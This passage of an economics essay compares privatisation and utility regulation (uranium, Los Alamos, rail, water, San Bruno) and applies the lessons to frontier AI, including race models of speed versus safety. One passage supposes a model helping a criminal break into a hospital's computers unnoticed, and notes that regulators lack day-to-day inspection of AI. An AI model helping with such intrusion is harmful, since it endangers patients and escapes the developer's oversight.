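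As a profit-seeking company, USEC had good reason to be reluctant to buy Russian uranium, because every delivery replaced uranium it could have enriched itself. To use invented figures, suppose USEC paid Russia $85 for a unit of enrichment, when producing one more unit in its own half-empty plant would have cost $60 in electricity. USEC would then lose $25 on each unit it bought, while the rest of the world benefited from a slightly lower risk of a stolen bomb.

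Joseph Stiglitz, co-author of the 1987 theorem on when ownership makes no difference, opposed the sale of USEC while he chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1995 to 1997. He argued that USEC would gain from keeping Russian uranium out. In *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002), he wrote that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of much larger deliveries and had paid to keep the refusal secret. USEC was still state-owned at the time but was preparing for its sale. Stiglitz was not a neutral witness, since he had lost the argument in the White House, but several later events fit his account.

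The first problem arose within months. The government had given USEC large stocks of natural uranium as part of the sale, and the prospect of their reaching the market helped push the price down. Russia was counting on selling the natural uranium it received in return for its deliveries, and it suspended shipments when it could not get an acceptable price. Congress provided $325 million to rescue the deal. In 1999 USEC asked for about $200 million in aid and threatened to resign as agent. The administration refused the request, and USEC remained the agent.

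USEC had also promised to keep both plants running until 2005, with exceptions. Officials had anticipated a financial crisis, so one exception released the company from the promise if its credit rating fell too low. Rating agencies cut its debt to junk in 2000, and it stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth the following year.

Yet the Russian purchase succeeded. The last delivery arrived in December 2013, and by the official count the programme had used up material equivalent to 20,000 warheads. For much of that time, it supplied the fuel for about a tenth of American electricity. The contract specified a tonnage that both governments could check, and Russia delivered it. But no contract ensured that the agent would take more when Russia offered it. If Stiglitz is right about that offer, bomb material stayed in Russia for years longer than necessary, though no theft occurred to draw attention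 to the delay.

USEC closed its remaining enrichment operation at Paducah in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in 2014 and re-emerged as Centrus Energy. The only commercial enrichment plant left in the country belonged to Urenco, a European consortium. Centrus has since installed new machines at the Portsmouth site with federal money, so the government is paying again for a capability it once owned. State ownership would have let the government run a plant at a loss for strategic reasons without first negotiating with shareholders. But it would not have changed the age of USEC's plants, which used enormous amounts of electricity, or the fall in demand after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

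### Los Alamos after 2006

The US government owns the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico but hires a contractor to run it. The University of California ran it from 1943 for a fee that was less than $10 million a year towards the end. After a series of security and safety failures and a shutdown of most of the laboratory in 2004, the government invited bids. A for-profit consortium of the university, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms took over in June 2006. Its fee could exceed $70 million a year, much of it dependent on performance, and it had to pay a state tax from which the university had been exempt.

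The government was paying more for management it thought would prevent accidents. In 2013 the director of Los Alamos halted most work in the laboratory's main plutonium building because of weaknesses in the procedures that prevent accidental chain reactions, and full operations did not resume for about three years. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store elsewhere in New Mexico. Workers hurrying to clear waste by a deadline had packed the drum with a wheat-based cat litter that reacted with the waste. The radiation leak closed the store for nearly three years.

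The government withheld about 90% of that year's fee and later replaced the consortium with a non-profit one, which took over in November 2018. The government could withhold the fee after an accident, but none of the fee had been for checking whether cat litter would react with nitrates. Still, one laboratory's record is not enough to establish that profit caused the failures. The university also had a bad record before 2006, and contamination incidents have continued since 2018. A similar profit-making consortium took over the Livermore weapons laboratory in California in 2007 and had no comparable disaster.

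### Prices and service

Privatisation has not affected prices in the same way as safety. In Buenos Aires, the winning bidder for the water concession offered to cut charges by 26.9%, but the regulator allowed a rise of 13.5% about a year later. Bills were lower in the first years and poor families got cleaner water, but the government took the service back in 2006, after Argentina's economic collapse and a long dispute over tariffs.

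Savings also may not reach customers. Benson cites an estimate from *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB* (Newbery and Pollitt, 1997) that privatising Britain's state electricity generator cut costs by about 5%. Newbery and Pollitt also calculated that shareholders gained more than the entire saving, while consumers and the government lost. The government had given most of the power stations that set the market price to two companies, which had little need to compete.

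Davis and Wolfram estimated that the extra output from American reactors was worth about $2.5 billion a year at wholesale prices. Most of that probably went to the plants' owners. Reactors run day and night and sell at a price that usually depends on the cost of gas or coal, so running one better earns its owner more without lowering household bills much.

Where taxpayers bought the service, privatisation saved less than it appeared to. Medicare paid 11% more per patient stay at nursing homes owned by private equity firms. In Mississippi, inmates served longer in private prisons, which used up half of the savings. Los Alamos National Laboratory cost more from the start of private management.

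British train fares rose by about a fifth in real terms between 1995 and the late 2010s, while the number of journeys more than doubled. The railway deserves some credit for the increase in passengers, although economic growth and road congestion also contributed, and public subsidy remained large.

Britain is now reversing rail privatisation. On 25 May 2025, South Western Railway became the first operator to return to public ownership under a 2024 law. Greater Anglia and c2c followed that year, and the government plans to take over the rest as their contracts end. It has frozen many fares in England until March 2027, but the freeze covers private operators too, so it doesn't show how ownership affects fares.

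As with Argentine water, performance since the transfers is hard to attribute to ownership because other factors also affected it. South Western had dozens of new trains standing unused when the state took it over, and Greater Anglia already had one of the best punctuality records in the country. Earlier takeovers have had mixed results. TransPennine Express cancelled far fewer trains after the state took it over in 2023, partly because a dispute about drivers' overtime ended, whereas Northern continued to cancel many after its transfer in 2020. Network Rail, which was already public, causes a large share of delays whoever runs the trains.

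It will take a long time to judge the effect of public ownership on fatal train accidents. Evans put the expected number of fatal collisions, derailments and overruns at 0.17 a year in 2019. At that rate, the chance of five years without one is about 42%. If public ownership doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 18%, so five years without a fatal accident would be weak evidence that the risk had not risen.

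### What explains the spread, and what AI shares

| Case | Could outsiders check what mattered? | Did poor quality cost the owner income? | Service before the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentine water | Mostly | Little, except through the contract | Poor |
| US reactors | Largely | Yes, when a reactor stopped | Safe but often idle |
| British track | Poorly | Mainly after a crash | Improving |
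| Nursing homes | Poorly | Little | Mostly private already |
| Mississippi prisons | Partly | No, longer stays paid more | Short of places |
| Russian uranium purchase | Deliveries yes, willingness no | No, buying less paid more | Working |

Inspection seems to explain the most about these outcomes, provided inspectors can notice what is going wrong. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that Wolak and Taylor partly credit for the sector's success in managing risk. Nursing homes had rules and inspectors too, but the things inspectors most needed to know about happened between visits. The US government can stop an AI model, as it did with Fable 5, but it has no equivalent of an engineer who walks around the plant every day and knows what a normal reading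 looks like.

Competition had good effects at the reactors partly because one company's electricity is the same as another's. An owner who closes a reactor for a month of repairs loses that month's sales but can sell at full output the next month. An AI developer that pauses for a month may lose customers to a better model and not get them back. A reactor owner also gets an automatic warning of a malfunction, because the reactor usually stops running and earning money. An AI developer gets no such warning when a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, because the model goes on answering paying customers as before.

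Public money alone did not protect quality. It paid for the nursing homes, the prisons and Los Alamos, and in each case the people at risk were not the buyers. The train-braking equipment is a more encouraging precedent because the state specified a device, required it by law and paid for most of it, but a comparable device for AI would first have to be invented.

The largest gains came where the old service was bad, as in Buenos Aires, or where its owner had little reason to run it well, as with the regulated reactors. Frontier AI has no failing public developer, so advocates of private control cannot count on a similar gain. A government that took over a developer would, like the British state with Greater Anglia, be acquiring something that already works and would have to avoid making it worse.

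## How price regulation of a monopoly affects its spending on safety

Governments have often left monopolies in private hands and limited their prices. Price-regulated private companies deliver most of the electricity in the United States and nearly all the tap water in England. Governments could regulate frontier AI the same way if a few developers came to dominate it, and some legal scholars already favour doing so. The effect on safety is unclear because a rule that holds prices down also changes what a company earns by making its service safer.

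### Whose valuation a monopolist acts on

Even an unregulated monopolist can choose the wrong quality. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced the problem to the information in prices. A company can learn from its sales what the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, would pay for better quality. It learns much less about customers who would stay anyway, and it cannot charge everyone more without losing the marginal customer.

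Suppose a company charges 100 businesses and 900 casual users $20 a month each. A more reliable service would be worth an extra $50 a month to each business and $2 to each casual user, or $6,800 in total. The casual users would leave if the price rose by more than $2, so the company can earn only an extra $2,000 a month from the improvement. If the improvement costs $4,000 a month, the company will not make it, even though customers value it at more than that.

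In general, a monopolist with n customers pays for an improvement when n times the marginal customer's valuation exceeds the cost, whereas the improvement is worth making when n times the average valuation exceeds the cost. The monopolist can therefore also spend too much, for instance on a feature that attracts undecided customers but matters little to established ones. Selling a separate business plan would solve the problem for some kinds of quality, such as faster answers, but it works less well for the safety of a model that every customer shares.

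Fixing the price weakens the incentive further. If the improvement cost only $1,500 a month, the unregulated company would make it and charge everyone $2 more. With the price fixed at $20, the company gains only from new subscribers. If 50 people join and each brings in $8 a month more than it costs to serve them, the company gains $400 a month, which is less than the improvement costs, so it doesn't make it. A lower cap that cut the margin from $8 to $4 would reduce the gain to $200.

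A regulator could order the improvement, but it would need to know how much customers value it on average. Spence identifies this as the hard question because it cannot be inferred from market prices. Even a correct average would leave out the improvement's value to people who are not customers.

### Price caps and rate-of-return regulation

A price cap fixes the highest price a company may charge for some years and lets it keep whatever it saves on costs. Under a five-year cap, a company that cuts $10 million a year from maintenance at the start of the first year keeps $50 million. If it waits until the start of the fourth year, it keeps only $20 million, because the regulator resets the price after the fifth year to reflect the lower costs. The company gains the same amount whether it saved the money by scheduling work better or by leaving old pipes in the ground. It may ask for the same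 maintenance money again at the next review, when the pipes are in worse condition, and customers will pay twice if the regulator does not notice.

Rate-of-return regulation lets prices cover a company's costs plus a set return on its capital. Suppose the regulator allows 8% and the company can raise money at 6%. Each $100 million of equipment then earns $2 million a year above the cost of raising the money. Inspections earn no profit, because customers only repay the inspectors' wages. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* gives the example of tree trimming, which keeps branches off power lines but brings the utility no profit.

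Suppose that $5 million a year of inspections would prevent the same faults as $100 million of new equipment that lasts 40 years. The company prefers the equipment, even though it costs customers about twice as much as the inspections in its first year: $8 million for the return on capital and $2.5 million for wear.

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, derived this bias for a monopolist that seeks the highest profit it can make within a limit on its rate of return. If capital costs r and the regulator allows s, the company keeps adding capital until the last dollar brings in only

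r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

a year. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator allowed it one more dollar of return. With r = 6%, s = 8% and λ = 0.5, the company treats capital as if it cost 4%. It has no such reason to hire more inspectors than it would at their full wage. The bias vanishes if the limit is so generous that it does not bind. If the regulator sets s exactly equal to r, the company earns the same whatever it does and has no financial reason to avoid waste.

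A bias towards equipment can improve safety where reliability depends on spare lines and stronger pipes. This fits Spence's suggestion that rate-of-return regulation may have attractions when quality can vary. The bias does not help where safety depends on people looking for faults. Its size is uncertain. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four studies from the 1970s that found too much capital in regulated electric utilities, but other studies from that decade did not.

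Real regimes mix features of rate-of-return regulation and price caps. Under rate-of-return regulation, prices usually stay fixed between reviews, so a company can profit by cutting spending before the next review. Under a price cap, the regulator usually includes a return on capital when it resets the price. A company can therefore have reason both to neglect maintenance this year and to ask for expensive equipment at the next review.

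### Power cuts

Electricity has the best statistics, because regulators record how often customers lose power and for how long. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) of American utilities from 1993 to 1999, some of which switched during that period from rate-of-return regulation to price caps or similar schemes. Service quality deteriorated where the new scheme lacked suitable quality controls, but improved where regulators added standards with rewards or penalties.

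CEG (2012) likewise concludes that price caps in Europe and the United States made power cuts longer, and that many regulators responded with rewards and penalties. One would expect longer power cuts if a company saves money on repair crews. But the report appears on the website of Vector, a New Zealand network company, and a utility benefits if regulators believe that low prices harm quality, so the American study deserves more weight.

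Weiss and colleagues examined 143 electricity distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the time customers spent without power fell by an average of 40% and the number of interruptions by 45%. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but the researchers also found a benefit from the incentives in their statistical analysis. Private companies performed better than public ones on average, but the worst performers were private.

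The effect of quality standards may be much smaller where service is already good. In *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper on 62 American utilities, Malla found that customers of utilities with quality standards lost power for 108 minutes a year, compared with 144 minutes elsewhere. After Malla allowed for differences such as the number of customers per mile of line, the standards accounted for a reduction of just under 4% in time without power and had no clear effect on how often the power failed. Utilities with standards spent more on operations and maintenance, which a price cap without quality standards discourages.

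So a regulator can hold down prices without losing quality if it also measures quality and sets financial rewards or penalties for it. But safety can be harder to measure than reliability, because customers notice a power cut within seconds, while a weak pipe can deliver gas normally for decades.

### A gas pipeline in San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a private utility, had laid the pipe in 1956 with defective welds. Its records wrongly described the pipe as seamless, and it had inspected the line using a method for detecting corrosion, which could not have found the defect.

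California set PG&E's prices to cover its costs plus a return on capital. But from 1998, a series of settlements fixed its gas transmission rates for several years at a time, which gave the company some of the incentives of a price cap. Auditors working for the state regulator later calculated that between 1999 and 2010 the gas transmission and storage business took in $430 million more than it needed to earn its allowed return. Since 1997 it had also spent about $40 million less on operations and maintenance than its rates allowed for.

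The $40 million that PG&E underspent comes to about $3 million a year, and nobody can show that the company would have used it to find the bad weld. PG&E had plenty of money for a better inspection, so the low price was not the cause. The price rule let the company keep what it did not spend, and the state's safety inspectors failed to notice its poor records. In 2015 the regulator imposed a penalty of $1.6 billion, about forty times the underspending, but a company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely may give little weight to the penalty for one.

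Mapes, Springett and Little (2023) argue that when a utility has a weak incentive to provide safe and reliable service, American federal regulators should treat this more as a problem with how they set rates than as one of service quality. Regulators could lower the return they allow a utility that neglects safety, refuse to let it charge customers for imprudent spending, or put safety money into an earmarked fund. If PG&E had been required to return unspent maintenance money to customers, it would have had no reason to underspend, though it could still have spent the money on the wrong inspection.

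### Water companies in England

The British government sold the English and Welsh water companies in 1989, and the regulator Ofwat has set their price limits, usually for five years at a time. Drinking water and bathing beaches improved in the decades after the sale, helped by European rules and regular outside testing. Sewage spills received less attention. In 2010 only about 7% of English storm overflows, the outlets that release untreated sewage when rain fills the sewers, had monitors, but all had them by the end of 2023. State-owned Scottish Water had monitors on far fewer of its overflows at that time, so public ownership did not guarantee better measurement.

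Rewards and penalties can also lead companies to falsify what they report. In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water had manipulated samples from its sewage works and misreported its performance, which had allowed it to avoid penalties. A court later fined the company £90 million for illegal discharges.

Ofwat also had to deal with the bias toward capital spending that Averch and Johnson described, even though it used price caps. It added much of the companies' capital spending to the asset value on which they earned a return, but treated running costs separately. From 2015, it gave companies a single allowance for capital and running costs because it was concerned that they were choosing new assets over maintenance.

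Thames Water, which serves about 16 million people in and around London, shows what can happen when a regulated monopoly has too little money of its own to absorb losses. Its debt rose from £3.4 billion to £10.8 billion between 2006 and 2017, while a group led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it. By 2025 the debt had reached around £17 billion. In May 2025 the water regulator, Ofwat, fined the company £122.7 million for sewage failings and improper dividends. Thames could not easily pay, and Ofwat agreed to collect only a fifth of the fine at first. After the investment firm KKR withdrew from a rescue that June, a group of creditors negotiated to take over the company and sought leniency on future penalties.

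A fine deters a company only if the company can pay and the regulator is willing to let it fail. Thames Water's customers cannot do without it, so the threat of its collapse gave the company leverage over the regulator. A frontier AI developer could acquire the same leverage if hospitals and government departments relied on it and it had promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

In July 2025 the government accepted a review's recommendation to abolish Ofwat and combine its work with that of the environmental and drinking-water regulators. A white paper in January 2026 added a chief engineer and regular checks on the condition of pipes and pumps to the plan. Ofwat keeps its role until the new body, which needs an Act of Parliament, takes over. For more than thirty years, Ofwat has worked mainly from companies' reports and comparisons of their costs. The plan would move English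 water towards the physical inspection that American nuclear plants already have.

### Regulating AI as a utility

Two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), make the fullest case for applying utility law to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies dominate several of these layers. They propose forbidding cloud companies from also owning businesses in the layers above, or requiring them to serve every customer on equal, published terms. Regulators could sometimes set prices too. Narechania and Sitaraman think the ownership ban is easier to enforce than a duty of equal treatment, because an official can see who owns what.

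Separation and equal-access rules mainly aim to stop powerful suppliers from exploiting dependent businesses. A separation rule, for example, would have prevented Amazon from both supplying Anthropic's computing and competing with it. An equal-access rule would need a safety exception for models such as Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release. Someone would then have to decide whether a developer withholding a model was protecting the public or excluding a rival.

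Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable. Who supplies whom may well be stable, and a separation rule requires only that. But a price cap depends on costs, which are far from stable.

The regulator would also have to decide what to measure. Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, stresses that incentive regulation depends on gathering information, auditing and sound accounts, including for service quality. An AI regulator could easily copy the indexes used for electricity, recording how often a model is unavailable and how many standard tasks it completes, but it has no comparable index for the chance of a catastrophe. If it capped prices and penalised only outages and wrong answers, a developer could save money by employing fewer people to look for unexpected behaviour,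 much as a utility can save by trimming fewer trees.

Many price caps rise with inflation minus a percentage for expected savings. If a water regulator expects savings of 3% a year and the company manages 2%, the cap is about 5% below cost after five years. The cost of a given AI capability falls by a large factor each year, so a wrong forecast leaves the cap much further from cost. Suppose a task costs $1 today and the regulator expects the cost to fall by 90% a year, but it falls by only two-thirds. After two years, the cap is 1 cent and the cost is 11 cents. A developer in that position would cut whatever it could, including safety work, or stop offering the service. If the regulator made the opposite mistake, the cap would be eleven times the cost, which is too high to protect customers.

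The regulator could reset the cap every few months, but the company would then have little reason to cut costs, because it would keep each saving only briefly. Capping the price of a new model would be even harder, because it has no cost history, and a developer could escape a cap on an old model by withdrawing it. The price of today's model also has to help fund training the next one. By deciding how much of that cost customers should bear, the regulator would influence how large a model the company could afford to build, which would give it some control over the pace of AI development.

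Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator doesn't have to forecast costs years ahead, but it does have to value the company's assets, which depends on how long they will last. A water pipe can last for many decades, so misjudging its life by a few years makes little difference. Large cloud companies have mostly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, but nobody knows how long today's AI chips will be worth running. With a return of 8%, $10 billion of chips would cost customers about $2.5 billion in the first year if the regulator assumed a six-year life, and about $4.1 billion if it assumed three. If it assumed six years and the chips were obsolete after three, $5 billion of their cost would not yet have been recovered. Either customers would pay the rest for chips that were no longer useful, or the company would take a loss and demand a higher return next time.

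The Averch-Johnson bias would also cause problems here. At a return 2% above the cost of capital, those chips would earn $200 million in their first year, while the salaries of safety researchers would earn nothing. The bias would also give a developer a reason to own data centres instead of renting computing power from Amazon or Google. Some of the extra chips might help safety research, which needs computing power, but the same chips can train a more capable model, and a regulator would struggle to tell which use had justified the purchase.

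People who want developers to take more time might still favor a protected monopoly whose prices cover its costs, because it loses little by delaying a model for six weeks. But the company would still need a reason to use that time for safety. Regulated reactors in the United States once had similar protection, and losing it did no visible harm to safety at the reactors that changed owners.

### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

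An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Competition usually gives suppliers good reason to cut costs and improve quality, but where duplicating a network costs too much, consumers may do better with a single network whose prices are capped and whose quality must meet a minimum standard (Brown and Sappington, 2023).

Narechania argues in *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a summary of an interview with him, that the rising cost of developing models is pushing the industry towards a natural monopoly, or towards a natural oligopoly with room for only a few companies. Suppose that each company must spend $10 billion a year on training, and that serving all customers costs $40 billion a year in total, however many companies share the work. This is a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because one company could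 do everything for $50 billion, while two would spend $60 billion. But customers might gladly pay a fifth more to have a choice of models and two companies trying to improve them. By contrast, a second set of power lines along the same streets could nearly double the cost of the network and would deliver identical electricity.

DeepSeek is evidence against the natural-monopoly view. Sitaraman, who supports regulation, wrote in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that this small Chinese company had met or exceeded the performance of the American leaders' AI with a fraction of the resources. The comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. The low training cost widely quoted in the press left out its earlier research, and the company could learn from methods that others had published, so catching up may be cheaper than leading.

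If so, any monopoly would cover only the newest capabilities and would last only until followers caught up, which might happen before a regulator had finished its first price review. Several developers already compete at the frontier, and customers can reach foreign models over existing internet connections. In such a market, a price cap would have no effect unless it was below the going price, in which case it would leave every developer with less money for safety, while customers could still turn to foreign suppliers that the regulator does not control.

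## How competition changes a developer's choice between speed and safety

Competition between developers lowers prices, but it also discourages caution, because a developer that pauses to look for faults may lose customers to a rival. Competition becomes a race when the reward for being first is large enough that each developer gains by speeding up.

### A small race model

The following model is an illustration and is not based on data. Each of n developers has one unit of resources and puts a share s into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its own s divided by the sum of all developers' s. If it wins, the chance that its system causes an accident is also s, so a winner that put 30% into speed has a 30% risk. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no accident, and the others get nothing.

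If the other developers together put T into speed, one developer's expected gain is

s(1 − s)/(s + T).

The developer does best where a little more speed would no longer change this gain, which requires

(1 − 2s)(s + T) = s(1 − s).

The developers are all alike, so suppose they all choose the same s. T is then (n − 1)s, and the condition becomes n(1 − 2s) = 1 − s, or

s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

Two developers each put one third into speed, and five each put in 4/9. With very many developers the share approaches one half.

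Two developers racing each other would both prefer a slower race. If each puts a one-third share into speed, each can expect a gain of 0.33. If they agreed on 10% each, each could expect 0.45. But either could then secretly increase its share to 23%, which would raise its own expected gain to 0.54 and cut its rival's to 0.27.

Now suppose that every developer also loses an amount equal to the prize in any accident, whoever causes it. If Q is the sum of the other developers' squared shares, one developer's expected gain becomes

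[s(1 − s) − s² − Q]/(s + T),

and the best choice satisfies

(1 − 4s)(s + T) = s(1 − s) − s² − Q.

When all choose the same s, Q is (n − 1)s², and the condition reduces to

s = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

The share falls to 1/5 with two developers and 2/7 with five. Fear of a shared disaster slows the race, but adding competitors still speeds it up.

The model has no penalty for delay, so a lone developer would invest almost nothing in speed and take forever. It assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the race, that safety spending never improves the product, that losers never cause accidents, and that developers cannot observe rivals and respond. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, so even the slower race may be much too fast for everyone else.

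*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) set out the early model that much of this literature follows. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and the chance of disaster is one minus that team's safety level. The parameter e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

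If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. If the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can see how close its rival is and takes only as much care as its lead allows.

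### The number of firms and what they have to spend

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the most complete treatment of market structure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster if they do. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and the risk of disaster rises.

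Their more surprising result is that there is a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to benefit from the arrival of AGI. Above it, the firms go on racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. The illustration with a shared loss behaves in the same way:

| Developers | Share put into speed | Each one's expected gain | Expected gain of one that quits while the rest carry on |
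| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |

With four or five developers, all of them would be better off if nobody built the system. But quitting alone is worse than staying, because a developer that quits gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if another causes a disaster.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this helps explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every company relieves the competitive pressure on each of them. The model shows that such behaviour can be sincere, but it can't rule out other motives. A company might also ask for rules because its smaller rivals could not afford to follow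 them.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many firms are competing. More resources can reduce the risk below the critical number of firms, but they increase it above that number.

The illustration shows this too, once the developers care about time. Suppose that more speed brings an uncertain arrival date closer, and that developers give less weight to distant events. The figures use a discount rate half as large as the yearly chance of arrival when a single developer puts everything into speed. When there are two developers, they expect to gain from the technology, so they put slightly more into speed to shorten the wait. Doubling their resources already shortens it, so the share they put into speed falls from 23.2% to 22.4%. When there are five developers, they expect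 to lose from the technology, so they put slightly less into speed to delay it. Doubling their resources reduces the delay whatever any one of them does, so the share rises from 27.3% to 27.8%.

These shifts are small, but the change of direction complicates plans to tax or ration computing power, because the right policy depends on how many serious competitors there are and how bad they think a disaster would be. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. That would benefit the remaining firms, but their customers might pay higher prices.

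### Restraint by one developer

A single firm can also make the race safer by committing to go slowly, if its rivals believe the commitment. UChicago Harris reports that in the economists' model, rivals should respond by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off.

In the illustration without the shared loss, if one of two developers makes a binding commitment to put 28% into speed, the other cuts its share from 33% to 32%, and the accident risk falls from 33% to 30%. The developer that made the commitment gains about 1%, and its rival gains about 9%. Each would therefore prefer the other to commit first. The commitment also has to be believable, but an outsider can hardly check how a developer divides its researchers' time.

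A government could make this kind of commitment by running its own developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry by a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, and the illustration suggests which ones. We can suppose that, in the version where every developer suffers from an accident, a public developer puts only 10% into speed.

If a public developer joins two private ones, the private developers respond to the extra competition by raising the share they devote to speed from 20% to 22%. The accident risk barely changes, falling from 20% to 19.8%. If the public developer instead replaces one of the two, the remaining private developer lowers its share to 15.5% and the risk falls to 13.3%. If a public developer joins five private ones, the risk falls from 28.6% to 27.3%, almost entirely because the public developer sometimes wins.

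So a government might do more for safety by taking over a leading developer and slowing it down than by founding a new one. This assumes that the public developer would be more cautious than private ones and could still win at the slower pace.

### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

If extra resources can increase risk, cheap computing can too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. It defines the safety tax as how much more a safe system costs than an equally capable unsafe one.

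Three numbers matter in their model. α measures how quickly safety improves with computing, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by

2^(α − θβ).

When α = β = 0.5 and greater performance makes safety no harder (θ = 0), cheaper computing improves the odds of avoiding disaster by 41%. If greater performance makes safety much harder (θ = 2), the odds worsen by 29%, so a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would drop to about 86%. Among identical developers, more expensive computing therefore improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI. People who expect more capable systems to be much harder to control should want computing to cost more, while those who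 expect the same methods to keep working should want it to cost less.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on its size and on which developer receives it. A large enough subsidy can reduce the risk to any chosen level by putting one developer so far ahead that it no longer needs to hurry, but a small subsidy can do harm. When the safety tax is high, Jensen and colleagues find it better to help the stronger developer than the weaker, because two evenly matched developers have the most reason to cut corners. Competition authorities usually prefer the leading firms to be closely matched, because customers then get the best prices.

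### Whether danger slows a race by itself

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competing developers would not slow down however great the danger became, even though a catastrophe would end their profits along with everything else. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whoever deploys first. A developer that waits faces the same 10%, so the risk gives it no reason to wait, however bad the catastrophe would be, and it decides based only on the prize for being first.

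In the illustration, the shared loss does slow the race, because a developer's own care changes the risk if it wins. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer believes its rivals would be just as dangerous. A developer that believes its rivals would be *more* dangerous has an extra reason to hurry, and can see hurrying as the responsible choice.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful result by modeling two firms that observe and respond to each other. In their model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, even when both firms are purely selfish. At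 intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Two competing firms may prefer to race even at a level of risk that would worry outsiders. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms advance at full speed, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. By the formula, both firms then profit more from racing forever than from advancing only as fast as safety knowledge, unless racing carries the equivalent of a constant risk of at least 10% a year. The firms count only their own profits, and concern for anyone else would lower this threshold.

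Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm with hidden capabilities can build a long lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by taking less care. When firms choose repeatedly, each can respond to a rival speeding up by doing the same, and fear of that response restrains both. Frontier developers release models every few months and follow each other closely, which fits the case of repeated choices better, although they often use their best systems internally before anyone outside has seen them.

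Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled how racing among three developers affects the length and risk of a takeoff, the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, when the developers race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research, chosen to serve their joint interest, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. If the developers remain free to race but must each spend 25% of their computing on safety, five times the assumed share, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

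The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that developers would race at the assumed speed. His figures therefore aren't evidence that a real race would be so dangerous. His comparison of policies is more useful. A rule about safety spending doesn't reduce what each developer can gain from speed, and Gan makes the same objection to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

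Gan also found that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. If all developers published their findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. But published findings also reach foreign rivals and criminals.

### Where customers pay for safety

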